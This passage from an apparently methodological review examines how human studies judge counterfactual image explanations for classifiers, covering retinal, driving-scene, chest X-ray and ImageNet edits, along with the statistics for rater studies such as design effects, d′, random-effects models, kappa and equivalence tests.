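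If an editing method can change an image in 20 directions, such as larger or darker, and makes 10 images for each, a teacher who judges every image has 200 judgements to make for a single classifier. The 2026 paper instead shows the teacher one collage of before-and-after pairs per direction, which would reduce the number to 20. This works only if a direction has the same meaning in every image, and the paper argues that its editing method ensures this.

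### Why agreement does not prove reliance

Even when the classifier's decision changes and every participant sees the target class, the classifier may not have used the feature people saw. The generative model may have added that feature for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Spanos and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, adding a blob that resembles a bus. If the classifier's decision changes, a viewer will conclude that the bus was responsible, but the classifier may have reacted to a change in the pixels that has nothing to do with buses.

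Similarly, a slight change in the texture of a retinal photograph might be enough to change a classifier's decision to "diseased". If that texture usually accompanies lesions in the training images, the generator may add lesions as well. An ophthalmologist and the classifier would then both judge the image diseased, the ophthalmologist because of the lesions and the classifier because of the texture.

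A researcher can find out by testing each part of the edit separately, as with the beard in the "blond" example. The numbers below are invented.

| Image | Probability of "diseased" if the classifier uses the lesions | Probability of "diseased" if it uses the texture |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Original with only the lesions added | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Original with only the other changes | 0.15 | 0.90 |
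| Full edit | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The original and the full edit have the same probabilities in both columns, so comparing these two images cannot distinguish the explanations. Participants would also give the same answers under either explanation, because they would see the same two pictures. Only the partial edits can distinguish the explanations. Real cases can be less clear, for example if the classifier needs both the lesions and the texture, or if pasting in a lesion leaves an edge that affects the classifier's output.

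Spanos and colleagues limit the problem by redrawing only the area around a named object and by using a generator that they did not train on the driving photographs. A generator trained on those photographs would pick up their statistical biases and might produce counterfactuals that make the classifier look better than it is. These measures don't remove the problem, because the redrawn area still differs from the original in more than the object.

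### How many edits people and classifiers need

The human evaluation in *V-CECE* measures how far classifiers and people diverge. The method starts from a "Stop" photograph with a list of the objects in it and finds the most similar photograph in the "Move" class. It then finds the set of additions, removals and replacements with the lowest total weight that would turn the first photograph's list into the second's. The weight of a replacement depends on how far apart the two objects are in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. An image generator makes the edits one at a time until the classifier outputs "Move" or no edits remain.

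For 11% to 15% of the images, depending on how the researchers ordered the edits, DenseNet never changed its decision, even after the generator had made every edit on the list. At that point the scene should have contained much the same objects as a photograph labelled "Move". Either DenseNet relies on something other than which objects are present, or the generator did not carry out the edits well enough.

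Thirty-one participants saw an original photograph and the numbered steps that followed. The researchers collected no personal information about the participants. They marked the step at which the label changed from "Stop", or chose "None of the above", and judged whether the image was free of severe visual flaws. The table gives the averages and the step expected if participants had marked steps at random. The random-choice column is not from the paper; it uses the average random choice for a sequence of n steps, (n + 1)/2.

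| Classifier | Edits until the decision changed | Step that participants marked | Expected from random marking | Images without severe flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 | 3.1 | 59.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.35 | 2.27 | 4.2 | 34.2% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 3.5 | 30.2% |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 | 3.7 | 56.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 | 2.0 | 69.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 1.6 | 81.2% |
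| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.37 | 1.8 | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 4.33 | 2.69 | 2.7 | 70.0% |

The four conventional image networks needed three to five more edits than people did. In the scene with the blocked lane, people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both chose "Move" after the first edit, which removed the car. DenseNet needed six edits, by which point the generator had also removed the pavement on the left and a building on the right, and had added a halo. Spanos and colleagues conclude that the Claude models, unlike the conventional networks, understand these scenes much as people do.

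The part of this conclusion about the conventional networks has better support. Each sequence ended when the classifier's decision changed, so participants could never mark a later step than that. They would therefore seem quicker than the classifier even if they marked steps at random, and this lead would grow with the length of the sequence. For the conventional networks, participants marked the change clearly earlier than random marking would explain. For Claude 3 Haiku and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, the participants' average is almost exactly what random marking would give.

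The small gap for the Claude models is therefore weak evidence of agreement. Many of their sequences had only one step, which participants could only accept or reject. Some may have felt that the classifier had switched to "Move" too early, but they could only answer "None of the above", which doesn't translate into a step number. If each sequence had continued for a few edits after the decision changed, participants could have placed the change either earlier or later than the classifier did.

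The sequences shown to participants were also unusually long for some networks. EfficientNet needed an average of 5.96 edits in the survey, compared with about four across the full set of driving scenes, and ConvNeXt needed 7.35, compared with about 5.5. The survey therefore probably overstates how far these two networks lag behind people. DenseNet's averages were nearly the same in both sets.

There is also some doubt about which question participants were answering. According to the main text, they marked the step where they believed the label *should* change. According to the appendix, they were asked for the step at which "they believe label flip is happening", which a participant could read as asking them to predict the classifier's output. Participants who read it that way, and who guessed that each sequence ended when the classifier changed its decision, could have always chosen the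 last step. The averages suggest that few did this.

The Claude models also had help from their instructions, which explained that the label depends on whether the car has to stop or move given its surroundings. That is close to how a person would understand the task, whereas the conventional networks had only learned from labelled examples. In one of the three ways of ordering the edits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also chose which edit to make next, so changes that a language model would rate as sensible tended to come first.

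Longer sequences also did more damage to the pictures. This makes it hard to say what finally changed a conventional network's decision, since the last edit arrives along with the accumulated flaws. (At one point the paper gives 59.7% as the share of DenseNet's images that were flawed, but its table and appendix give it as the share that were not.)

Even a classifier that changes its decision when people do can respond oddly to some edits. The edits that most often changed Claude 3 Haiku's decision to "Move" included removing roadside vegetation, which has little to do with whether a driver must stop. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they included removing poles and streetlights. Spanos and colleagues describe their survey as an early insight from a modest group of people, and they have not yet measured how much participants agree with one another. They tested Claude versions from March 2024 to February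 2025, so the results may not hold for newer models.

### When the class should stay the same

In *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023) say that a counterfactual image should change the classifier's decision while people agree that the true class has not changed. They consider a counterfactual of a cat successful if the classifier labels it a dog and everyone still sees a cat.

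Their system, ZOOM, needs no labelled test images. The user types in a list of attributes, such as "beard" or "pale skin", and the system finds out how to change each one in pictures from an image generator. It then searches for the combination of changes that makes this sum as small as possible:

α · L_target + β · L_struct + γ · L_attr

L_target is small when the classifier gives the wrong answer, L_struct when the edited image has much the same structure as the original, and L_attr when the true class is unchanged according to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. If the classifier detects glasses, L_attr stops the search from simply adding or removing glasses. The weights α, β and γ set the balance among the three terms.

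The edits that remain show what else the classifier responds to. A cat-or-dog classifier was especially sensitive to green eyes and vertical pupils, and a glasses classifier to bushy eyebrows. To check that ZOOM finds real faults, Luo and colleagues trained an age classifier on deliberately imbalanced data. The data contained 10,000 images of young people with a fringe and 10,000 of older people without one, but only 100 of each of the other two combinations. ZOOM correctly identified the fringe as the attribute this classifier was most sensitive to.

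CLIP can be wrong about whether the class has changed, so the researchers also asked people. Thirty-four participants, all educated to at least undergraduate level, answered ten questions about whether an edited image and its original still belonged to the same class. Each participant chose one of two links, which determined their group. For human faces, participants agreed that the class was unchanged in 94.1% of cases in one group and 90.8% in the other. For animal faces, the figures were 89.9% and 88.3%.

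In another ten questions, participants had to tell edited images from real ones, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 62.1% and 71.8% of the time for human faces, and 51.3% and 50.6% for animals. So the animal edits looked real, but people could often spot the edited faces.

The agreement rates are high, but a participant who agreed with everything would have scored 100%. Including some pairs in which the class really had changed would have shown whether people were paying attention. The remaining 6% to 12% also matter because Luo and colleagues retrain the classifier on the edited images, labelling each with the classifier's prediction for the unedited version. If an edit really turned a young face into an old one, retraining would teach the classifier a mistake.

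Retraining made the classifiers' decisions much harder to change by editing the image. After 25 rounds of searching for such an edit, the original age classifier had kept its decision for 19.5% of images and the retrained one for 97.4%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed (86.1% before retraining and 86.3% after).

The criterion is difficult to apply to age. The classifier was trained to detect *perceived* age, and its output moved towards "older" when ZOOM shortened a person's hair or made the face less joyful. People may well think such a face looks older too, in which case the classifier's response was correct and the edit has not exposed a fault.

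As with closeness, the right criterion depends on what the image is for. If it is meant to show how an eye would look with a disease, people who know the disease should be able to see it. If it is meant to test whether a classifier can be misled, as in ZOOM, the true class has to stay the same, or the classifier's new answer would be correct. If researchers want to learn what an unfamiliar classifier relies on, they should keep images whether or not participants see the target class. Images in which participants don't see it can reveal shortcuts, and the others can show where the classifier works properly.

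In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) apply the unchanged-class criterion to a shortcut of known strength in classifying pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Patients with a severe effusion are less mobile, so hospitals more often X-ray them lying down than standing up. The two positions give different views, and a classifier can learn to use the view as a sign of effusion. The researchers trained ten classifiers with an increasingly strong artificial link between view and effusion. They then edited X-rays to change the view, which should leave any fluid as it was.

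The effusion prediction changed for 11% of the images without the artificial link and for 47% with the strongest link. An ordinary test on real X-rays showed little sign of this problem, with the area under the curve (AUC) between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers added view-changed X-rays to the training data, the prediction changed for only 11.5% of the images under the strongest link.

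This test assumes that the generator changed the view but not the fluid. When the researchers' generator, RadCF, changed the view, separate effusion classifiers matched the original label for only 72.6% of the images. Some of these mismatches must be classifier errors, because the classifiers also make mistakes on real X-rays. In other cases, RadCF may have accidentally added or removed fluid, which would make a changed prediction correct. A radiologist could help separate these cases by comparing the two X-rays.

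### Which classifier checks the flip

The same paper shows how much a flip rate can depend on the classifier used to calculate it. Xing and colleagues edited X-rays to make an effusion appear or disappear, then tested the same edited images with six publicly available classifiers. The table gives the flip rates for RadCF and for an older method, a variational autoencoder with extra training to make a set of classifiers label its edited images as intended.

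| Evaluating classifier | AUC on real X-rays | Cut-off for "effusion" | Flip rate, RadCF | Flip rate, autoencoder with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchXRayVision, trained on CheXpert | 0.756 | 0.757 | 32.0% | 66.6% |
| TorchXRayVision, trained on NIH | 0.823 | 0.507 | 41.6% | 69.6% |
| TorchXRayVision, all datasets | 0.852 | 0.317 | 45.0% | 67.3% |
| CheXzero | 0.864 | 0.496 | 45.4% | 62.7% |
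| RAD-DINO with a simple classifier | 0.853 | 0.101 | 47.2% | 69.1% |
| TorchXRayVision, ResNet-50 | 0.864 | 0.103 | 47.2% | 76.6% |

RadCF's flip rate ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%. With classifiers the researchers had trained for the evaluation, its rate was 65.9% and the autoencoder's was 99.1%. Anyone comparing flip rates from two papers could mistake differences between the evaluating classifiers for differences between methods.

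The cut-off is the probability above which a classifier's output counts as "effusion". Xing and colleagues chose a cut-off for each classifier that maximised the sum of sensitivity (the share of real effusions detected) and specificity (the share of effusion-free X-rays correctly cleared). With a common cut-off of 0.5, an X-ray with a probability of 0.3 would count as free of effusion for every classifier, even though 0.3 is well above the chosen cut-off for two of the six. Part of the variation would then come from differences in how the classifiers scale their outputs.

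The ranking of the methods varied much less across the six classifiers than the rates did. Four classifiers ranked the seven methods or variants identically, and the other two reversed only the same pair in the middle. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings as the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total. Seven methods give 21 pairs, so one reversal gives a tau of (20 − 1)/21, or 0.905. The average tau over all pairings of the six classifiers is 0.949. Xing and colleagues reasonably conclude that the comparison between methods is more trustworthy than any single rate. They could check this with all six classifiers only for effusion, and they assume it holds for edits to view, sex and age.

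A higher-ranked method can produce less realistic images. The autoencoder with extra training ranked first with every classifier and RadCF ranked second, but the autoencoder's effusion images scored far worse than RadCF's on a standard computed measure of realism (12.82 against 0.83, where lower is better).

Xing and colleagues use these six classifiers, none of which was the one being explained, to estimate whether an X-ray now shows an effusion. The classifiers' flip rate is therefore an automated substitute for class change as a radiologist would perceive it. When a counterfactual is meant to explain a particular classifier, the decision has changed if that classifier's own output crosses the cut-off it uses in practice, even if the outputs of six other classifiers do not.

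The other classifiers' outputs can help interpret such a case. If the edit changes only the explained classifier's decision, it is more likely to be adversarial or to involve a shortcut peculiar to that classifier. It is more likely to have added something that looks like fluid if all the classifiers' decisions change. But classifiers trained on X-rays from the same hospitals can share a shortcut, so all of them may output "effusion" for an image in which a radiologist sees none.

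## Designing and analysing a study that asks both questions

A study needs separate questions about proximity and class change because an edit can do well on one by failing at the other. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) asked 20 people to rate edited photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to train and test classifiers. In one item, an algorithm was meant to turn a siamang, a black gibbon, into a gorilla, but it left the photograph almost unchanged. Although 80% of participants found the result realistic, only 20% saw meaningful features of a gorilla. The researchers would have counted this failure as a success if they had asked only about realism or closeness. A question about the gorilla alone would also have been inadequate, because any photograph of a gorilla would have passed, however different from the original.

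The study compared three methods. DVCE, the researchers' proposed method, guides a diffusion model much as Ilanchezian and colleagues later did for retinal photographs. SVCE changes the pixels directly and stays within a fixed distance of the original. Blended Diffusion, which produced the failed gorilla, is an image editor that the researchers adapted for the purpose. A year later, *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) compared DVCE with its own newer method, also called DiG-IN, in a study with 30 participants. The table shows how often participants said that an image had each property.

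| Study | Method | Realistic | Meaningful features of the target class | Proximity question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | DVCE | 34.7% | 62.0% | 45.0% |
| DVCE | SVCE | 24.6% | 48.4% | 50.6% |
| DVCE | Blended Diffusion | 52.2% | 38.7% | 31.0% |
| DiG-IN | DiG-IN | 76.0% | 81.3% | 89.1% |
| DiG-IN | DVCE | 40.4% | 63.7% | 73.8% |

### Choosing the images

Papers on counterfactual images usually show a few examples, and Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, warn that these may be cherry-picked. They recommend evaluating a method on all the data, including the cases where it fails. Participants can't rate thousands of images, so a user study needs a random sample from a pool that the researchers describe. The DVCE study used photographs picked at random from the ImageNet test set, and the DiG-IN study used 30 cases drawn at random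 from more than 3,000.

A random sample still represents only its pool, and both pools contained only edits between similar classes, such as one breed of dog and another. Väth and colleagues also tested DVCE on less similar pairs, some of which crossed from animals to food, such as cheetah to pizza. With the classifier from the DVCE user study, the flip rate fell from 84% for similar pairs to 68% for the others. Other trained classifiers also assigned 66–76% of the edited images to the target class for similar pairs, but only 45–54% for the others. Leaving out the less similar pairs is reasonable because few people need explanations for them, but the ratings then apply only to similar classes.

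The settings researchers choose for each method can also decide a comparison. Augustin and colleagues used one fixed setting for DVCE and the largest permitted distance for SVCE. Their appendix gives two accounts of the settings for Blended Diffusion. In one, they used a single setting whose results looked closest to the originals on average while still showing the target class. In the other, they tried six settings on each photograph and kept the image with the highest confidence. The second procedure would give Blended Diffusion six attempts where DVCE had one, and would favour strong edits over faint ones. A reader can't tell which procedure produced Blended Diffusion's 31.0% for subtlety.

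The DiG-IN study has a different selection effect. Augustin and colleagues left out every case in which either method failed to reach a confidence of 0.8 in the target class, so the ratings describe only successful edits. They do not report how many cases they left out. Suppose that a method succeeds in 70 of 100 cases, and that participants see the target class in 80% of those, or 56 images. A reported rate of 80% would then be compatible with a rate for all cases of anywhere from 56% to 86%, depending on how many of the 30 failures participants would have seen as the target class.

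Dropping a case when either method fails also removes the cases in which only one method succeeded. Those cases show the clearest differences between the methods, so excluding them tends to make the less reliable method look better than it is. In the DiG-IN study, either method could have been the less reliable one.

The practice is common in research on image editing. The user study for *CannyEdit* (2025), a method for editing photographs from text instructions, showed participants only edits that had followed the instruction well. Väth and colleagues recommend that counterfactual methods automatically reject any image that fails to change the classifier's decision. This is sensible for a tool that people use to understand a classifier, but in a user study it hides the cases in which people see the target class but the classifier doesn't predict it. It is better to sample successes and failures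 separately, show both, and report the flip rate beside the ratings.

### Wording the questions

In the DVCE study, participants saw the original photograph and three edited versions, and typed in the numbers of the images that fitted each question. They could name several images or none. The questions were:

- "Which images have meaningful features in the target class?"
- "Which images look realistic?"
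- "Which images show subtle, yet understandable changes?"

In the DiG-IN study, participants rated whether each counterfactual image "is realistic", "shows meaningful features of the target class" and "changes mainly the class object". They also chose the better of the two images or judged them equal.

The question about features does not fully capture perceived class change, because a participant can truthfully say that an image has features of the target class and still not think it shows that class. For example, Augustin and colleagues point out that when the target class is basketball, DVCE may add some features of a basketball without producing a coherent ball. To measure perceived class change, researchers can ask what the image shows and offer the original class, the target class, "neither" and "can't tell" as answers.

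The proximity questions differ even more. "Subtle, yet understandable" combines two properties, so a participant who rejects an image may have found the change too large or too obscure. "Changes mainly the class object" is about changes outside that object, so an edit that replaces a small dog with a huge one of another breed could pass without being subtle. This wording also suits the newer method, DiG-IN, which penalises only changes to the background, while DVCE penalises changes everywhere. DiG-IN's lead of 15 points on this question is good evidence that it protects the background better, but it doesn't show that its images are closer to the originals overall.

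"Realistic" can also mean either that an image looks like a real photograph of anything or that it looks like a real photograph of the target class. In the DVCE study, Blended Diffusion scored highest for realism and lowest on the other two questions. Augustin and colleagues say this is because it tends to change images too little or in ways unrelated to the target class. For example, it turned a jellyfish into something that looked real but had no features of brain coral, the target class. Researchers who only want to know whether people can spot a generated image can use an odd-one-out task instead.

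Asking which image is better gives a clear ranking. Participants preferred DiG-IN in 59.5% of comparisons and DVCE in 18.1%, and rated the two equal in 22.5%. But one participant may have judged mainly on realism and another on how well the image showed the target class. A preference also doesn't show that the chosen image is a good counterfactual, since both may be poor.

Researchers who want images that are both close and convincing also need to count how often the same person judged the same image to be both. Neither paper reports this, and the averages only set limits on it. In the DVCE study, participants saw features of the target class in DVCE images in 62.0% of answers and subtle changes in 45.0%. The two judgments must coincide at least 7% of the time, because the percentages add up to 107, and at most 45.0% of the time. For SVCE the range is 0% to 48.4%. These ranges overlap, so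 the published figures don't show which method achieved both more often. In the DiG-IN study, the range is 70.4% to 81.3% for DiG-IN and 37.5% to 63.7% for DVCE. These ranges don't overlap, so DiG-IN achieved both more often, if one accepts the study's proximity question.

### Reference images and the original

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them breeds or species that most people don't know. In one printed DiG-IN example, a Walker hound becomes a redbone, another hunting dog. To help participants, Augustin and colleagues showed them four randomly chosen training images of the target class. The description of the DVCE study mentions no such images, so its participants may have had to rely on memory.

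Reference photographs change what the participant does. Someone who knows redbones compares the image with that knowledge, while someone who doesn't looks for whatever the four photographs have in common, which may be irrelevant to the class. Many ImageNet photographs of the tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding it, and Augustin and colleagues found that counterfactual images for "tench" contained human faces and hands. A participant who has just seen four anglers could take hands for a meaningful feature of a tench. The participant would then have learned the classifier's shortcut from the references, and would agree with the classifier because both relied on it. Photographs with varied backgrounds, chosen by someone who knows the class, would make this less likely.

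The original photograph is also a reference, which participants need to judge proximity, but it gives away the answer to the question about class. A person who sees a goldfinch beside an altered goldfinch, and reads that the target class is "junco", knows what the edit was meant to do and may be more willing to call the result a junco. Participants in both studies saw the original and the name of the target class throughout.

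A study can avoid this by asking the questions in two rounds. In the first, participants see edited and unedited images one at a time, in mixed order, and name the class of each, as in masked grading. In the second, they see each edited image beside its original and judge how close the two are and what else has changed. The paired images come second because participants who had already seen them might remember the originals when naming the classes.

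### Control images

The siamang item shows why controls are useful. It was an accidental control, because Blended Diffusion had barely edited the photograph. Four of the 20 participants still reported meaningful features of a gorilla, perhaps because both animals are black apes, and four did not call the photograph realistic. With one item and 20 people, these numbers are rough, but they suggest that some of the 62.0% for DVCE would have appeared without any edit, and that even a real photograph would not score 100% for realism in this format.

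Three kinds of control image separate the possible reasons for a "yes".

| Control | What it shows about class ratings | What it shows about proximity and realism |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited photograph | How often people see the target class when nothing has changed | The best score a participant would give to a real image |
| Reconstruction without a class edit | Whether redrawing the image is enough to suggest the target class | How much damage the generator does by itself |
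| Edit towards an unrelated class | Whether people take any visible alteration for the target class | How far an edit of similar strength moves the image |

Many diffusion methods can produce reconstructions with little extra work. DiG-IN, for example, first finds settings that make its generator reproduce the original photograph almost exactly, before editing it. If participants rate this reproduction as poorly as the finished edit, they are objecting to the generator rather than to the edit. For the last control, a researcher might edit a chest X-ray to enlarge the heart and ask participants whether it shows fluid around the lungs. This would reveal participants who answer "yes" to every X-ray that looks tampered with.

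None of these controls shows whether the classifier contributed anything to what people see. Väth and colleagues ran DVCE with an untrained classifier whose weights were random. This classifier assigned none of the edited images to the target class, as expected, but five trained classifiers assigned between 14% and 23% of them to that class. Väth and colleagues attribute this to a second classifier, resistant to adversarial examples, that DVCE uses to steer the edit. When they removed it, the share fell to between 0% and 4%. Participants might also have seen the target class in some of the images made with both classifiers, even though the classifier being explained had learned nothing.

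DiG-IN needs a similar check. It first replaces the original class name with the target class name in a text description of the photograph, and a text-to-image model redraws the picture to match. It then adjusts the result until the classifier's confidence is high. For the redbone, the confidence was 0.00 after the first step and 0.99 at the end. The generator learned what many classes look like during its own training, so people may recognise the target class after the first step, before the classifier has had any influence. Having people rate the images from both steps would show how much of the 81.3% came from the classifier's guidance.

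A study of proximity can use pairs of real images as a control. In *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026) tested whether edited cross-sections of the retina still appeared to come from the same eye. Four clinically trained readers each judged 240 pairs of images: 60 for each of three editing methods and 60 pairs of real images. In each set, half of the pairs came from the same eye and half from different eyes, so a reader who always answered "same eye" would be right only 50% of the time. The readers didn't know which method had made an edit. The real pairs showed how well they could recognise an eye without any editing. For two of the methods, readers did about as well as on the real pairs. For the third, a version of SDEdit tuned only for realism and successful editing, they judged edited images to come from a different eye more often than from the same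 one.

### Assigning images to participants

Participants in both ImageNet studies saw the competing edits side by side, in random order and without the names of the methods. This makes small differences visible and allows the methods to be compared within each person's ratings. However, each rating then depends on the other images on the screen, so an average edit looks better beside a bad one. DVCE's realism scores, 34.7% and 40.4%, come from studies with different rivals, photographs and classifiers, so the difference between them means little.

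For the question about class, it is better for each participant to see only one version of each photograph. Suppose there are 60 photographs in six versions each, three edited by different methods and the three controls. The researcher makes six lists of all 60 photographs, with each photograph in a different version on each list. Each list has ten photographs in each version, so every participant judges all versions equally often. With 30 participants, five work through each list, which gives 1,800 answers, or five for each of the 360 images.

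DiG-IN's participants could stop when they liked, and each rated between 1 and 30 pairs. An average over all answers therefore gives more weight to people who rated more pairs, and they may differ from those who stopped early. *One Evaluation Is Enough* (2026), a paper on image editing, averages the ratings for each case before comparing the methods, so every case counts equally. But an average based on one rating is far less certain than one based on ten, and averaging by case also hides that the same people rated many cases.

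Rules for excluding participants belong in the plan too. *CannyEdit* gave people a preliminary test and excluded those who were poor at telling edited photographs from real ones. This makes the main test harder for the editing method, so it is stronger evidence for the method if the edits still pass. But the result describes only people who are good at spotting edits, and a researcher who chose the cutoff after seeing the main results could shift those results in either direction.

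### How much 600 answers are worth

Thirty participants who give 20 answers each produce 600 answers, but those answers are not independent. A lenient participant is more likely to say "yes" to each image, so the twentieth answer adds less information than the first. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between participants. If the average rate of "yes" is 50% and ρ is 0.1, participants' rates have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so many would say "yes" to between a third and two thirds of the images.

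The design effect is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of the average. With m answers from each participant it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9

Dividing 600 by 2.9 gives about 207, so the 600 answers carry as much information as one answer from each of 207 people. The 95% margin of error for a rate of 50% is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), which is 4 percentage points when n is 600 and nearly 7 when n is 207.

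Collecting more answers from the same people adds little information. If each of the 30 participants gave 100 answers, the design effect would be 10.9, and the 3,000 answers would be equivalent to 275 independent answers. However many answers they gave, the effective sample size could never exceed 30/0.1, or 300. Sixty participants with ten answers each would still give 600 answers, but these would be equivalent to 316 independent answers.

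The design effect is larger when people give unequal numbers of answers. To calculate m in the formula, square each person's number of answers, add the squares and divide by the total number of answers. If 15 people gave 30 answers each and 15 gave 10 each, the total would still be 600, but m would be 25 and the design effect 3.4, so the 600 answers would be equivalent to about 176 independent ones.

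This calculation applies to a single rate, such as the 62.0% for DVCE. When the same people rate two methods, a lenient participant raises both scores. Much of that leniency cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, so the difference can be more precise than either score. SVCE scored 5.6 points higher than DVCE on subtle changes, but you would need each participant's answers to tell whether chance could explain the gap. Neither ImageNet study reports a margin of error.

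### Separating sensitivity from a readiness to say yes

Suppose that participants call 78% of the edited retinal images "diseased". Whether this is impressive depends on what they say about unedited images of healthy eyes. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity, d′:

d′ = z(rate for edited images) − z(rate for unedited images)

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive for higher rates and negative for lower ones.

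| "Diseased" for edited images | "Diseased" for unedited images | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10% | 0.77 − (−1.28) | 2.05 |
| 78% | 50% | 0.77 − 0 | 0.77 |
| 78% | 78% | 0.77 − 0.77 | 0 |

The first group tells edited images from unedited ones well. The second does so much less well and says "diseased" readily. Under the theory's usual assumptions, a participant shown one edited and one unedited image and asked which is diseased would pick the edited one about 93% of the time with a d′ of 2.05, and about 71% of the time with a d′ of 0.77. The 78% alone would not distinguish the two groups from each other, or either of them from people who can't see the edit at all.

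The calculation assumes that the impression of disease follows a bell curve of the same width for edited and unedited images. It also fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. To avoid this, analysts usually add 0.5 to each count of answers and 1 to each total. A higher d′ also doesn't show why participants perceive a difference. Either a convincing lesion or visible damage from the generator could raise it, so the reconstructions need their own comparison.

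### Models with random effects for raters and images

Participants are not the only source of correlation. Some photographs are easy to edit, and everyone likes the result. A model with random effects for both raters and photographs takes this into account:

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = β₀ + β₁M + rᵢ + sⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that rater i says "yes" to an edit of photograph j, and M is 1 for one method and 0 for the other. The term rᵢ is the rater's leniency, and sⱼ is how favourably people judge edits of that photograph. The model treats the raters and photographs as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each varies. The researcher is mainly interested in β₁, the difference between the methods. If it is 0.7, switching methods doubles the odds of a "yes", for example from 50% to 67%.

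The siamang example shows that a method can do well on average and still fail on particular photographs. The model therefore needs another term that lets the difference between the methods vary across photographs, and preferably one that lets it vary across raters. Without these terms, the margin of error around β₁ is usually too narrow to support a claim about new photographs or new raters.

The number of photographs also limits precision, and adding raters doesn't remove that limit. If the true difference between two methods varies across photographs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average difference over 30 photographs, the number used in the DiG-IN study, has a margin of error of about 7 points however many people rate each image.

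Resampling is an alternative that needs fewer assumptions. The researcher repeatedly draws new samples of both raters and photographs from the data and recalculates the result each time. The spread of these results gives the margin of error.

Even a large study can have a wide confidence interval. *ATune* (Goyal, Ruiz and Meisami, 2026) had 157 people make 9,253 choices between retouched versions of the same photographs. In one comparison, people chose the version made by the paper's program 50.5% of the time, with a 95% interval from 46.8% to 54.2%. About 700 independent choices would give an interval that wide.

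The simplest outcome to model is whether the participant both saw the target class and judged the image close. Separate models for each question can then show whether a method falls short on class change or on closeness. With three methods and three questions, as in the DVCE study, there are nine possible pairwise comparisons between methods, so researchers should decide in advance which one matters most.

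### Agreement between raters

Agreement statistics show whether participants are applying a common standard. Fleiss' kappa, which works with any number of raters, corrects the observed agreement for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of rater pairs that give the same answer, averaged over the images. Pₑ is the share expected if raters answered at random but gave each answer as often as they actually did. Posada and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67 for their four readers. If the readers said "same eye" about half the time, Pₑ would be 0.5, and two readers would have agreed on roughly 83.5% of the image pairs.

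Kappa depends heavily on how common each answer is. If 90% of the answers in a study are "yes", two people would agree 82% of the time by chance, and the same observed agreement of 83.5% would give a kappa of only 0.08. A low kappa for a method whose edits nearly always succeed may therefore reflect a lack of variety in the images. Readers can check for this if the study reports the raw agreement and the share of each answer alongside kappa. Kappa is also more informative when the sample includes failed edits and controls.

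High agreement doesn't make the answers correct, because four readers who all look at overall brightness could agree and all be wrong about whose eye it is. Disagreement isn't always a fault of the study. If half the participants understand "close" as "the same animal" and the other half as "the same picture", their disagreement shows that the question has two meanings, and averaging the answers would hide this. Neither ImageNet study reports an agreement statistic, but Augustin and colleagues publish the percentages for every DVCE image, and the siamang example comes from those.

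### No significant difference does not mean equivalent

Researchers often hope to find no difference, for instance between edited and real images. A non-significant test can't establish this, because a small or noisy study can miss even a large difference. To support a claim of equivalence, researchers have to decide beforehand what size of difference is negligible, then show that all plausible values of the difference lie within that margin.

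Two results from Goyal and colleagues illustrate this. In the comparison that came out at 50.5%, the rival was the language model Claude Opus 5, which adjusted the same photographs in the same editing software. In another, people chose the program's versions over those of specialised retouching models 46.3% of the time, with an interval from 41.5% to 51.2%. Both intervals include 50%, so neither difference is significant at the usual level. Suppose that anything between 45% and 55% counts as a tie. The first interval, 46.8% to 54.2%, lies wholly inside that range and supports a tie. The second doesn't, because it extends to 41.5%, which would be a clear defeat. With a stricter range of 47% to 53%, even the first would be inconclusive. (The standard test of equivalence uses a 90% interval, which is slightly narrower, but the conclusions here would be the same.)

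An equivalence test should check whether accuracy is below chance as well as above it. In the user study for *CannyEdit*, people saw a real photograph beside an edited one and had to say which was edited. General users picked the edited one 49.20% of the time, close to guessing. People with training or experience in AI-generated images picked it only 42.00% of the time, which the paper treats as even better evidence that the edits pass for real. But if the shortfall from 50% is more than chance, these participants could tell the two images apart and drew the wrong conclusion, perhaps because the edited photograph looked cleaner. The edits would then have deceived people without being indistinguishable from real photographs.

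The retinal reader study leaves a similar question open. For each method, the four readers gave 240 answers. If they were right about 85% of the time on both real and edited pairs, the difference between the two rates would have a margin of error of more than 6 percentage points, even if all the answers were independent. The readers could therefore have done about as well on the edited pairs as on the real ones despite a modest loss of identity. The problem is worst when researchers compare groups of people, because experts are scarce. The expert groups in CoCoX, a study of explanations for image classifiers, were too small for a non-significant result to show that experts and lay participants judge alike.

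## How domain expertise affects the judgments

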